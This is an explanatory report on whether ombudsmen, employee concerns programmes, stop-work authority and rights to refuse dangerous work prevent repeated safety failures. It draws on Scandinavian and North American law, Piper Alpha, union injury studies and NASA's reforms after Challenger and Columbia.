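# Internal ombudsmen and stop-work rights: do they prevent repeated safety failures?

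## What these channels are and how they might prevent a second accident

Internal safety channels let people in a hazardous organisation report a danger, or halt a dangerous job, without relying on their supervisor's goodwill. Oil companies, nuclear operators, railways, hospitals, aircraft makers and, more recently, AI developers run them. Companies or their regulators set up many of these channels after a disaster, when investigators found that someone had known about the hazard but had either kept quiet or failed to get it addressed. The channels are meant to give the next person who knows of a danger a way to raise it. It is hard to establish whether they prevent similar failures, partly because their powers vary widely and partly because major accidents are rare.

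### Ombudsmen

An ombudsman is a person or office that hears employees' concerns and is outside the chain of managers from a worker's supervisor up to the chief executive. Some ombudsmen only advise in confidence, while others investigate.

Practitioners call the confidential adviser an "organizational ombuds". The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) gives the profession's existing rules beside a proposed rewording, and the two versions agree on nearly everything that matters for safety. The ombudsman listens, explains the options, refers people to other offices and may tell senior leaders about a pattern of problems without naming anyone. The ombudsman does not make business decisions, rule on disputes or conduct formal investigations. The ombudsman needs a person's permission to act on their concern, unless the ombudsman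 can do so without exposing them. Confidentiality does not apply when the ombudsman sees an imminent risk of serious harm.

A less obvious limit is that an ombudsman does not accept formal notice on the organisation's behalf, so an engineer who reports a cracked valve only to the ombudsman has not formally told the company. The International Ombuds Association's *Frequently Asked Questions About Ombuds* explains that ombudsmen can promise near-absolute confidentiality because they are outside management and do not accept notice for it. MacAllister (2022), in *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice*, recorded the drafters' worry that some ombudsmen had begun reporting to compliance departments, which weakened their claim to confidentiality. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges US states to pass a model law under which nobody could compel an ombudsman to disclose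 what a visitor said, with an exception for imminent harm.

The investigating ombudsman originated in government. In 1990, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described the typical ombudsman as someone who investigates selected complaints and issues non-binding reports with recommendations. Companies can create a hybrid by policy, and the International Ombuds Association lists one type that works mostly informally but can also investigate and publish reports. BP's ombudsman, appointed in 2006, looked into workers' concerns in this way. Neither the government version nor the hybrid can order a repair. Their influence comes from establishing facts and, where the charter allows it, publishing them.

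The title "ombudsman" is a poor guide to what an office does. The International Ombudsman Association's *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do* (2020) notes that some American compliance officers and customer service staff have the title without following the profession's standards, so anyone judging such an office has to read its charter.

### Concerns programmes and advisory boards

An employee concerns programme is a company office, common in nuclear power, that receives and investigates safety concerns. Unlike the confidential adviser, its staff record each concern and must reply to the employee who raised it.

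The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encourages these programmes but does not require them. In its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), the Commission expects every licensed company to maintain a workplace where employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the Commission without fear of retaliation, although no regulation requires this. The Commission also accepts that a separate concerns programme may be impractical for a small firm, so companies decide much of the design themselves.

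The US Energy Department, which runs nuclear sites, has a formal order on employee concerns. Brouillette (2019), then the deputy secretary, described its broad scope in *Department of Energy Order 442.1B, Department of Energy Employee Concerns Program*. A concern is a good-faith statement that an activity, policy or practice should be "improved, modified, or terminated", or that the employee has suffered retaliation for speaking up. Federal employees and the staff of contractors and subcontractors may all use the programme, confidentially or anonymously. The department encourages people to try their supervisor first but doesn't require it.

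A safety advisory board is a panel, often of outside experts, that reviews safety and advises management or the directors, usually without power to give orders. The directors or the chief executive pick its members and, in most cases, the questions it examines. A worker with an urgent worry can't normally bring it to the board, though members may interview staff. The board depends heavily on what the company lets it see, but it can compare sites. A panel with access to the maintenance records of six plants may notice that all six have been postponing the same inspection, a pattern that a technician at one plant could miss.

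Some industries also have a confidential reporting system, in which an outside body receives reports, removes the names and passes on the lessons. That body can warn a whole industry about a hazard, but it doesn't control operations at any particular site.

### Stopping work and refusing it

Stop-work authority is a company or regulatory rule that lets any worker halt a job that seems unsafe. US federal regulations (eCFR) require offshore oil and gas operators to give all personnel the authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority", who is in charge of the whole facility, decides that the danger does not exist or has passed. The operator must record that decision in writing.

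So the most junior person on a platform can stop the job, and the most senior can start it again.

A right to refuse is a legal right to decline work that one reasonably believes is dangerous, without being punished for it. The International Labour Organisation's *Convention concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment* (1981) protects workers who leave a situation they have reasonable justification to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. A worker whose belief was reasonable can still be protected if it turns out to be wrong. The Department of Energy's *DOE Order 440.1B* gives federal staff a comparable right to decline an assigned task.

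A refusal withdraws only one person, so if a welder refuses a job and the supervisor finds another welder, the hazard is still there. A stop halts the whole crew. In some countries, a safety representative, a worker chosen by colleagues or a union to act on safety, can partly solve this problem by halting work on everyone's behalf.

The table compares the usual forms; individual charters and national laws vary.

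| Channel | Who creates or appoints it | Who may use it | What it can order | Whom it reports to | Who or what protects the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman who advises | The organisation's leaders | Anyone in the organisation | Nothing | The most senior leaders | The ombudsman's silence |
| Ombudsman who investigates | A legislature, or the organisation | The public or staff, depending on the charter | Nothing binding; can investigate and recommend | The appointing body, sometimes the public | The charter and whistleblower law |
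| Employee concerns programme | The company or agency | Staff, often contractors too | An inquiry, rarely a repair | Senior managers outside the user's own line | Confidentiality, company policy, retaliation law |
| Safety advisory board | Directors or the chief executive | Mainly the people who appointed it | Nothing | Directors or the chief executive | Usually no special protection |
| Stop-work authority | The company, sometimes under a regulator's rule | Any worker on the job | An immediate halt | The person in charge, who decides on restart | Company policy, sometimes a regulator |
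| Right to refuse | A legislature | A worker, about their own task | Only their own withdrawal | A supervisor, then often an inspector | Statute, through an agency or court |

The last column deserves some suspicion because legal protection mostly comes after the punishment. The Department of Energy's *Avenues for Reporting Safety and Health Concerns within DOE* directs nuclear workers to the US Labor Department, which enforces a ban on retaliation against employees who report violations or refuse to take part in them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that an employer's adverse action counts as retaliation only if the protected act was at least part of the reason, so a worker must connect the punishment to the report to win. Secrecy protects people earlier, but an investigator may be unable to ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, and on a team of four the content of a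 report may identify its author anyway.

### What counts as the same failure

A safety failure can recur for technical reasons, when the same component or physical mechanism fails again. It can also recur for organisational reasons, when the same weakness in how people make decisions, inspect or respond to warnings causes another failure, perhaps involving quite different equipment.

Suppose managers at a refinery put off inspecting a valve to save money, and the valve fails, causing an explosion. The company replaces every valve of that type. Three years later a corroded pipe bursts after managers put off its inspection too. The company has fixed the valve problem, but the organisational cause of the first accident has recurred.

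Reporting channels should be judged mainly on whether they stop the same organisational failure from recurring. Engineers can remove a faulty valve without any new office, but a channel exists to carry warnings about hazards that nobody has listed yet. If organisational causes are described too loosely, for example as "poor communication", any two accidents will share one. A fair comparison has to name the particular failure, such as managers overruling inspectors to keep to a schedule, and check whether it also occurred in the second case.

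The word "safety" can also mislead. Process safety means preventing rare, large releases, fires and explosions, with measures such as pressure relief, alarms and pipe inspections. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, cuts and other injuries that usually hurt one person at a time, with measures such as handrails and gloves. A site can improve personal safety while neglecting process safety, and its injury rate will look excellent until an explosion occurs.

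The channels themselves may favour visible, personal hazards, because the offshore stop-work rule, the international convention and the ombudsman's exception to confidentiality all depend on danger being imminent. A colleague working at height without a harness meets that test, but a pipe wall that loses a millimetre a year doesn't, at least until very late, and nobody on deck can see the loss.

### The steps between a warning and a lasting repair

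For a channel to prevent an accident, someone has to notice the hazard and then speak up or stop the job. The warning must reach somebody with the power to deal with it, and that person must act. Finally, the fix has to last through budget cuts and changes of staff.

Put invented probabilities on these steps: 0.8 that someone notices, 0.6 that they speak, 0.9 that the warning reaches a person with power, 0.5 that this person acts, and 0.7 that the fix lasts. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of getting all the way through is

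0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15.

About 85% of hazards get through, even though none of the individual figures looks terrible. If a trusted ombudsman raised the chance of speaking up from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of hazards stopped would rise from 15% to about 23%. Even if everyone who noticed a hazard spoke up, it would reach only 25%. Raising the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9 would do more, stopping 27% of hazards with the chance of speaking up still at 0.6.

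More witnesses don't solve this either. If twenty people see the hazard, one of them will almost certainly get a warning through. But if every warning goes to the same manager, who acts half the time, and fixes last 70% of the time, the chance of a lasting fix cannot exceed 35%.

With stop-work authority, workers can stop the current job themselves without finding someone powerful who will listen, so fewer steps have to succeed. Using the same figures, the job stops 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6). The later steps apply again at restart, when the person in charge decides whether anything needs to change.

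In real workplaces, the steps also affect one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission observes that employees' willingness to raise concerns depends partly on how well the company resolves them. If managers began to act on 80% of warnings, and the share of people who speak up rose from 60% to 80% as a result, the total would be about 32%. Conversely, people will probably stop calling a hotline if nothing is done about their reports. The Commission warns that its recommended practices may achieve nothing without further effort from site management.

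### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a company that averages one major accident every ten years creates a channel and then goes ten years without an accident. People would naturally credit the channel.

If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of having none in a given period is e^(−rate × years). At an average of one accident per ten years, the probability of a decade without accidents is e^(−1), or 0.37, if the channel has no effect, and e^(−0.5), or 0.61, if it halves the risk. The second figure is about 1.6 times the first. After ten years without an accident, someone who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise the probability that the channel halves the risk from 50% to only about 62%.

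If an organization averages one accident a decade and its channel has no effect, the chance of 30 years without an accident is about 5% (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05). It therefore takes about 30 accident-free years to reject "no effect" at the 5% level. A channel that halves the risk has only a 22% chance of producing such a run, so most channels this effective would fail the test. A single accident is also weak evidence that a channel doesn't work, because even with the risk halved, there is a 39% chance of at least one accident in a decade.

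Halving is also a generous assumption. In the worked example, the ombudsman raised the chance of speaking from 0.6 to 0.9, which cut the share of hazards that get through from 85% to 77%. If accidents fall in proportion, they fall by about 9%. The probability of a decade without an accident then rises from 0.37 to 0.40, a difference no company could detect from its own accident record.

Even pooling many sites provides limited evidence of whether these channels prevent accidents. Ten plants that each average one accident a decade would be expected to have ten accidents in ten years if the channels had no effect, and five if they halved the risk. But even with no effect, chance would produce five or fewer accidents about 7% of the time, assuming the plants are properly comparable. Researchers who have measured reporting channels in railways, companies and hospitals have therefore mostly counted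 events that are more common than disasters.

Timing also biases comparisons of accidents before and after companies create a channel. They tend to create channels after unusually bad years, which tend to be followed by ordinary ones whatever anybody does. If a thousand identical plants each have a one-in-ten chance of an accident every year, about a hundred will have one this year. If those hundred all appoint ombudsmen who have no effect, about ten will have another accident next year, a 90% fall. A sound comparison needs plants that had accidents and did not create a channel. These are hard to find because a disaster usually brings a new channel, along with new managers, new equipment and more inspectors.

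Reports are more numerous than accidents, but a change in their number is harder to interpret. Suppose a site has 100 hazards and workers report a fifth of them, producing 20 reports. If reports double to 40, workers may trust the channel more and be reporting two-fifths of the same hazards, or the site may now have 200 hazards, with workers still reporting a fifth. A drop in reports may mean that hazards have been repaired or that workers fear retaliation, a condition US nuclear regulators call a "chilled work environment". To tell which explanation is right, someone has to count the hazards independently, for instance by inspecting a sample of the equipment and checking how many of the defects workers had already reported.

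## Legal rights to stop dangerous work, from the 1970s to the North Sea after Piper Alpha

Sweden gave employees a legal right to choose their own safety representatives in 1912, before any other country, according to the Swedish sociologist Kjellberg (2019). The power to halt a dangerous job came much later. In 1974, amid strikes, faster production and more radical unions, Swedish legislators strengthened the representatives' position. Norway made representatives compulsory in all but its smallest firms in 1977. Canadian provinces and US regulators also began in the 1970s to protect individual workers who refused dangerous tasks.

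These rights differ in what triggers them, who decides when work restarts, who pays for a mistaken stop, and what protects the person who called it.

### How a Scandinavian stop works

In Norway, a safety representative may halt work if they judge that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that nothing else will avert it. The labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, gives the rule in English in *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*. Representatives may halt only as much work as the danger requires, so one who sees the wall of a trench cracking can clear the trench but can't close the whole building site. They must tell the employer about the halt, and the reason for it, without delay. The work stays halted until the inspectorate decides whether it may continue.

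Halting work is the exceptional part of a safety representative's role. Arbeidstilsynet's *Safety Representative* describes someone who mostly acts as a go-between and helps the employer with prevention.

In Sweden, the danger must be immediate and serious before a safety representative can halt work, and the representative must first ask the employer to fix it if the employer could do so at once. Naturvetarna, a union for scientists, tells its representatives that the danger must concern a specific job and be too urgent for them to reach the nearest manager. Representatives can also halt work that somebody is doing alone. The paper workers' union, Pappers, supplies a form, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), on which the representative describes the task, the danger, the likely consequences of continuing and any suggested remedy. The employer and the representative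 each keep a copy.

If the employer accepts the stop and removes the danger, work resumes. An employer who disagrees can call in Arbetsmiljöverket, the Swedish Work Environment Authority, which decides whether the job stays halted. A Swedish or Norwegian manager who is behind schedule can't overrule the representative on their own authority. On an American offshore platform, the person in charge of the facility decides whether work stays halted.

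In both countries, the employer, not the representative, bears the cost of lost production, even if the inspector later finds that the job was safe. Swedish law also forbids employers from obstructing representatives or worsening their working conditions because of their role. The rest of the crew has less formal protection, because they are following the representative's instruction and did not have to refuse the work themselves.

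All this depends on a workplace having a representative. Swedish workplaces with five or more regular employees should have one, and the unions have about 1,500 regional representatives for workplaces that don't. But regional representatives may enter only where the union has members and there is no joint safety committee (Daver, 2026, *IF Metall backar om portade skyddsombud*). Three state inquiries since 2007 have favoured wider access, but parliament has repeatedly voted it down. In November 2026 the metalworkers' union IF Metall shelved its attempt to win access through collective agreements and returned to seeking a change in the law. An employee would probably find it hardest to stop a job alone in the workplaces that remain closed to regional representatives because they have no union members.

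Representatives have less authority over individual cases. The Swedish Labour Court ruled in 2026 that they may not act for a particular employee without that person's consent, though three of its seven members disagreed, according to Lund (2026), in *AD*.

### Refusing a task in Canada and the United States

In Canadian law, the individual worker starts the process by refusing dangerous work. Saskatchewan legislated first, in the early 1970s, and Ontario's law, from later in the decade, sets out a staged procedure. A worker who has reason to believe that a machine or the state of the workplace is likely to endanger them or a colleague refuses the task and tells the supervisor. The employer must investigate immediately, with the worker and a workforce representative present. Many cases end at this stage because the employer fixes the problem or the worker is satisfied.

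A worker who is still unconvinced can continue to refuse, but now needs reasonable grounds, which is a stricter test than the first. A provincial inspector then investigates and decides. Meanwhile, the employer may give the worker other duties and may offer the disputed job to someone else, but only after telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it. This partly addresses the problem of a supervisor quietly finding another welder, because the second welder at least knows why the first one refused.

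Canadian law bans reprisals for a proper refusal. Under the separate federal code, which covers industries such as railways and airlines, employees idled by a refusal are paid until the end of the shift. The employer can reclaim wages from the person who refused only after all appeals have ended, and only if that person knew the refusal was unjustified.

American workers have weaker protection. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 contains no general right to refuse dangerous work, so the Labor Department created a limited one by regulation in 1973. The Supreme Court considered that regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

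At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, conveyors carried appliance parts overhead, and a wire screen caught anything that fell. Maintenance staff had to go onto the screen to clear it. In June 1974 one of them fell through and died. Less than two weeks later a foreman ordered two men onto the screen, and they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands on their files.

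The justices unanimously upheld the regulation. It protects a worker who refuses a task in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to get an inspector. Where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to correct the danger. The employer can give the task to someone else, and no official has to approve restarting the work.

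The regulation bars employers from treating workers who refuse dangerous work worse than others in a similar position, but the Court added that it does not require employers to pay them for the work they refuse. A worker whom a court later judges to have acted unreasonably can lose the job as well as the wages. Workers can't sue under the safety act themselves. They must complain within 30 days to the Labor Department, which may not take the case.

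American labour law also protects workers who walk out together, with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven machinists who had left a bitterly cold workshop as a group.

### How often workers use these rights

Sweden publishes a yearly count of the stops that employers dispute. The figures below come from Arbetsmiljöverket's annual report for 2025. The last column counts uses of a slower procedure, in which a representative who is unhappy with the employer's answer asks Arbetsmiljöverket to rule on a hazard.

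| Year | Stops that employers referred | Inspections following those stops | Requests under the slower procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 | 606 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 | 485 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 | 523 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 | 424 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 | 469 |

The pandemic accounted for 30 of the stops and 103 of the requests in 2021. Without those cases, the 2025 total looks more unusual.

Even so, 112 is a small number for a country with about 96,000 union-appointed safety representatives. In 2025, Swedish employers disputed roughly one stop for every 860 representatives. The count leaves out stops that employers accepted, which may well be the ones where the danger was most obvious. The totals can't show whether representatives rarely need the power, rarely dare to use it, or get hazards fixed because managers know they have it.

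The authority's tables count cases and inspections but don't show what share of stops inspectors upheld. That figure would help, but it would be hard to interpret because officials often get the two sides to agree on a solution and make no ruling, and in other cases they decide from documents and telephone calls.

When Canada's federal government narrowed its legal definition of danger in 2013, ministers said that officers had found no danger in more than 80% of refusals over the previous ten years. The figure is a poor measure of misuse because officers saw only the disputes that the employer's own investigation had failed to settle. If an employer responded to a refusal by repairing a broken guard, the refusal had worked, but no officer ruled on it.

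Swedish representatives mostly stop work over hazards to individuals. In 2025, the most common reasons included threats and violence and problems in the indoor environment. Health and social care accounted for 36 of the disputed stops, education for 19, and a combined group of many other industries, including manufacturing and construction, for 37. Very few of these cases can have concerned process safety.

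The slower procedure is better suited to hazards that develop gradually, such as a thinning pipe, because an inspector can order the employer to deal with them long before they become an immediate danger. Representatives used this procedure about four times as often as employers disputed a stop.

A steelworks project in the northern city of Luleå shows that work may stop only after people fall ill. About 20 people became ill during groundwork for the new SSAB plant in spring 2026, according to Omni's *Ny paus vid SSAB:s stålverk*, a news digest. Tests found raised levels of nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide in the machine cabs. Before construction began, the county administration had warned SSAB that the ground was heavily contaminated and asked for more checks. The union Seko requested a stop and demanded a risk assessment before work resumed. SSAB later paused the site again when workers'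 gas alarms detected hydrogen cyanide at levels below the exposure limits. The second pause was an improvement because it followed an alarm rather than illness, although the digest attributes the decision to the company and not to a safety representative.

Unions also struggle to find people willing to take the role. For Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a polling firm ran focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Union participants said that people feared falling out with managers and colleagues, and that those on insecure contracts worried about losing their jobs if they were seen as troublemakers. Employers' groups also mentioned conflict and the role's poor image. The organisations chose their own participants, so the study can identify deterrents but can't show how common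 they are. In the blue-collar unions, the number of local representatives fell by about 15% between 2012 and 2020.

### The North Sea after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, off north-east Scotland, started a fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990.

He concluded that the day shift had probably removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That night the other pump failed. The night crew started the pump under maintenance without knowing its valve was missing, because the platform's permit system and shift handover had not passed the information on. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited.

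A right to stop work could have done little to prevent the pump's restart, since the people restarting it did not know of any reason to stop. The right is more relevant to what happened next. Managers on two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, which shared pipelines with Piper Alpha, kept production going after they learned of the fire. They had the authority to shut down but hesitated to use it. Giving every worker the same authority would not obviously have stopped production sooner.

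The British government introduced safety representatives offshore in 1989, before Cullen had finished his inquiry. In the US National Academies' *Lessons from Offshore Operations in Other Regions* (2018), Steve Rae, who survived the disaster, described how the system developed. Workers on each installation elect representatives by constituency, and the manager has to set up a safety committee and provide training and support. Onshore, British law had instead let recognised unions appoint the representatives. Offshore representatives could investigate, inspect and take complaints to management, but they could not halt work, as Scandinavian representatives could. Parliament added protection against victimisation in 1992.

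Cullen's recommendations went much further than worker representation. Following them, the government moved offshore regulation to the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, and required each operator to submit a "safety case", a document showing that it had identified and controlled its major hazards.

For a detailed field study in the 1990s, *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*, Whyte (1999) interviewed offshore workers, onshore managers and government inspectors. He concluded that the post-Cullen regime had failed to protect the workforce from hazards and that the regulator had let the regime deteriorate. He placed these findings in the context of an industry cost-cutting programme that began in 1993, and noted that operators had also cut costs after the oil price crash of 1985–86, shortly before the Piper Alpha disaster.

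If Whyte is right, cost-cutting, one organisational cause of Piper Alpha, returned within about five years of the fire, even though no second platform exploded. But "cost-cutting" is too vague to establish that without comparing particular decisions from before and after 1988, such as postponed repairs or skipped handover checks. Whyte also argued openly from a Marxist position and had help from the offshore workers' union OILC, which may have influenced whom he reached and how he interpreted their answers. His interviews are good evidence that some workers distrusted the system, but they don't measure accident risk.

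Industry sources later acknowledged some of the same weaknesses. According to Rae, workers complained that the 1989 rules had too many grey areas, and in 2009 the industry set up a group that surveyed the workforce. Respondents considered representatives and committees critical to involving workers in safety, but companies applied the rules inconsistently. The original regulations had not specified how inspectors would check compliance. In response, the Health and Safety Executive began checking systematically whether representatives could do their job, about twenty years after the rules were made, through a dedicated inspection programme covering elections, training, time off and how committees worked.

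Rae, an insider summarizing the survey at a workshop, said the representatives welcomed these inspections, but some people still feared the role would harm their careers. His summary did not include injury rates or the number of hazards corrected.

No fire or explosion on a British platform has since come close to killing as many people. Little of this can be credited to the representatives, because they were introduced along with a new regulator, safety cases and better emergency shutdown valves on pipelines.

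### Whether representatives reduce injuries

Many researchers and trade unionists believe that legal rights to stop dangerous work are effective only when a union or another organised group supports the workers who use them. The dispute goes back to the Robens committee, whose 1972 report shaped British safety law. According to Whyte, the committee blamed poor safety largely on apathy and thought managers and workers had a natural common interest in improving it. Nichols and Armstrong challenged this view in 1973 with a study of five accidents at a factory whose motto was "Safety before Production". All five happened while workers were trying to keep production going or restart it. The workers were under pressure from foremen, and their bonuses depended on output. A worker who stops a machine in those conditions loses money for the whole team, so a legal right to stop is of limited use without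 colleagues' support. Five accidents in one factory can illustrate this problem but can't show how common it is.

Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They used a 1990 survey in which managers of British workplaces reported serious injuries, and compared manufacturing sites with different safety arrangements, adjusting for differences such as size. Sites with a joint committee of managers and workers, with all the worker members chosen by unions, had about 5 serious injuries per 1,000 employees, compared with about 11 where management handled safety alone.

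Trade unions have quoted this halving ever since, but the survey covered workplaces at only one point in time. Managers who already took safety seriously may have been more willing to accept a union committee, so the difference may be due to the managers rather than the committees. The injury counts may also not be comparable, because a site with an active committee may record injuries that another site ignores. Fenn and Ashby (2004), in *Workplace Risk, Establishment Size and Union Density*, analysed a later British survey and found more reported injuries where more employees belonged to unions. That could mean that unions do nothing for safety, that dangerous workplaces attract unions, or that union members report more injuries.

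Deaths are much harder to leave out of the records. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had roughly 15 to 30% fewer traumatic injuries, such as amputations and fractures, and about 30 to 80% fewer deaths, depending on the statistical model. They also reported more minor injuries. The most likely explanation is that union miners report more of their injuries, since there is no obvious reason for a mine to have fewer serious injuries but more minor ones. This casts doubt on any study that relies on total injuries, including those whose results are unfavorable to unions.

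Morantz adjusted for mine size and other characteristics, but could not assign unions to mines at random. The range for deaths is wide because there were few deaths to analyse. Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no such benefit.

Newer work has tried to address the objection that unionised sites differ in other ways. *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2022) compares American workplaces where a union narrowly won a recognition vote with those where it narrowly lost. Such narrow results are close to chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. After a narrow win, government inspectors visited more often, cited more violations and imposed larger penalties, and a worker representative accompanied them more often. This is the best evidence that union organisation itself changes what happens to a complaint, but the study measures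 enforcement, and more citations do not necessarily mean fewer injuries.

In *Does "Right to Work" Imperil the Right to Health?*, Zoorob (2018) looked at workplace deaths across US states from 1992 to 2016. He estimated that laws weakening union finances had reduced union membership and so raised the rate of workplace deaths by about 14%. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways that affect safety, so his causal claim is weaker than Sojourner and Yang's.

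None of these studies separates the power to stop work from the other things a union does, such as training members, bargaining over staffing and calling inspectors. They also don't prove that the backing has to come from a union. At the National Academies workshop, several participants pointed out that elected representatives offshore don't have to be union members. Rick Engler, then a member of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, agreed that other structures could work if they gave people the confidence to speak up together. He noted that American offshore workers in the Gulf of Mexico had essentially no unions, while about 90 of the country's 140 refineries did.

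The evidence is thinnest for the large accidents that prompted many of these reforms. Explosions killed 13 miners at a unionized mine in Brookwood, Alabama, in 2001, and an explosion killed 29 at Upper Big Branch, a non-union mine in West Virginia, in 2010. Most deaths in coal mines come from roof falls, vehicles and machinery, one or two at a time, so Morantz's estimate mainly reflects those. Eighteen years of data contain too few explosions to show whether unions prevent them as well.

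## Channels for dissenting engineers at NASA and in nuclear plants from 1986

A safety representative who sees a trench wall cracking can order everyone out. An engineer who thinks a part will fail is often hundreds of miles from the machine, has no right to stop anything, and must convince a manager. NASA and the American nuclear industry have both built channels for these engineers. Nuclear plants also have an outside regulator that can keep them shut, whereas NASA decided for itself when the space shuttle could fly.

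### Challenger and the first reforms

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to hold back hot gas. The company recommended waiting until the rings were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight, 53°F (12°C). NASA managers on the conference call disputed the reasoning. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and withdrew the advice. Gas burned through a joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

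The engineers had noticed the hazard and spoken up in time. But the presidential commission chaired by William Rogers found that the senior officials who approved the launch never learned of the engineers' objections. Nobody from NASA's safety staff had joined the call. The commission called NASA's arrangements a "silent safety" system. After the next shuttle disaster, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recalled that budget cuts had left that system short of people, independence and authority.

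NASA set up a new safety office at its headquarters and, in 1987, the NASA Safety Reporting System, a confidential system like the one pilots use. An outside contractor handles the written reports.

The reporting system would have done little for the Thiokol engineers. They had argued openly, under their own names, and had one night to win the argument. A confidential form helps someone who is afraid to speak, but the managers who heard these engineers did not pass the objection on to their superiors.

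### Why the warning about foam did not get through

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The hole let in hot gas when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

Foam had come off the same part of the tank before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted seven such losses in the 72 missions with usable pictures, according to the findings that Spaceflight Now reproduced. The board explained that the shuttle's design requirements did not allow for this debris, but managers had come to treat it as a repair job between flights. After a serious strike in October 2002, they kept flying, partly because they wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

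Engineers saw the January strike on film soon after launch and wanted better pictures of the wing. Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch photographs, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, whether the military could take some, and Hale agreed to try. NASA (2011) describes this request in a case study for its staff. According to the extract published by Spaceflight Now, the board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The chair of the mission management team asked who needed the pictures, found no formal requirement for them and ended the effort.

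As a result, the engineers could not get the pictures without evidence of damage, which they needed the pictures to find. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, drafted an email calling the decision wrong. The draft mentioned the posters around NASA that told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He never sent it, and later told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

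Formally, Rocha could do more than send an email. NASA officials assured the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board concluded that this was not true in practice. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but did not press the engineers' case or ask hard questions of their own. The confidential reporting system was also poorly suited to a 16-day flight because it depended on written reports passing through a contractor.

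Better pictures might not have saved the crew, but the board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough.

The Challenger disaster began with a rubber seal and the Columbia disaster with foam, but they shared an organisational cause. In both cases managers had grown used to a defect that the design did not permit, and they expected worried engineers to prove that it was dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed both losses on failures of NASA's organisational system as well as on hardware. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had already written a book about Challenger, helped the board make this comparison, so the investigators may have been primed to see similarities. Still, the parallel is fairly specific, and records of refused requests support it.

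### NASA's channels after Columbia

The board wanted engineers outside the shuttle programme to control its technical requirements and decide on exceptions. NASA responded by creating a system of independent technical authority. Engineering, safety and medical specialists now report to headquarters through their own line of command, so a project manager under pressure to launch does not control their budgets or careers. They can refuse to waive a technical requirement, rather than only advise against a waiver.

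NASA also opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. Its engineers run their own tests and analysis for any programme, and employees can ask them to look at a problem. In the Columbia case, such a group could have argued for the pictures without first asking the shuttle managers to define a requirement. NASA's ombuds programme gives staff a confidential adviser at each centre.

The formal dissent procedure is aimed most directly at what went wrong in 1986, because it stops managers from keeping an objection from the people above them. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. If they dissent formally, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and the document goes to the next level of management. Managers can still reject the objection, but the dissenter can appeal as far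 as NASA's administrator.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both openly declared the shuttle Discovery not ready to fly because more foam might come off. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The objection had reached the person with the final say, and he accepted the risk knowingly. Discovery flew safely the next month, but one safe flight can't settle whether he was right.

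The foam problem was harder to fix. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for resuming flights. NASA launched anyway in July 2005, and a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank. No one was hurt, but the technical failure had recurred, and NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank.

After Columbia, the shuttle made 22 flights without another loss before it retired in 2011. That record gives little evidence of whether the new channels worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss was already about two in three.

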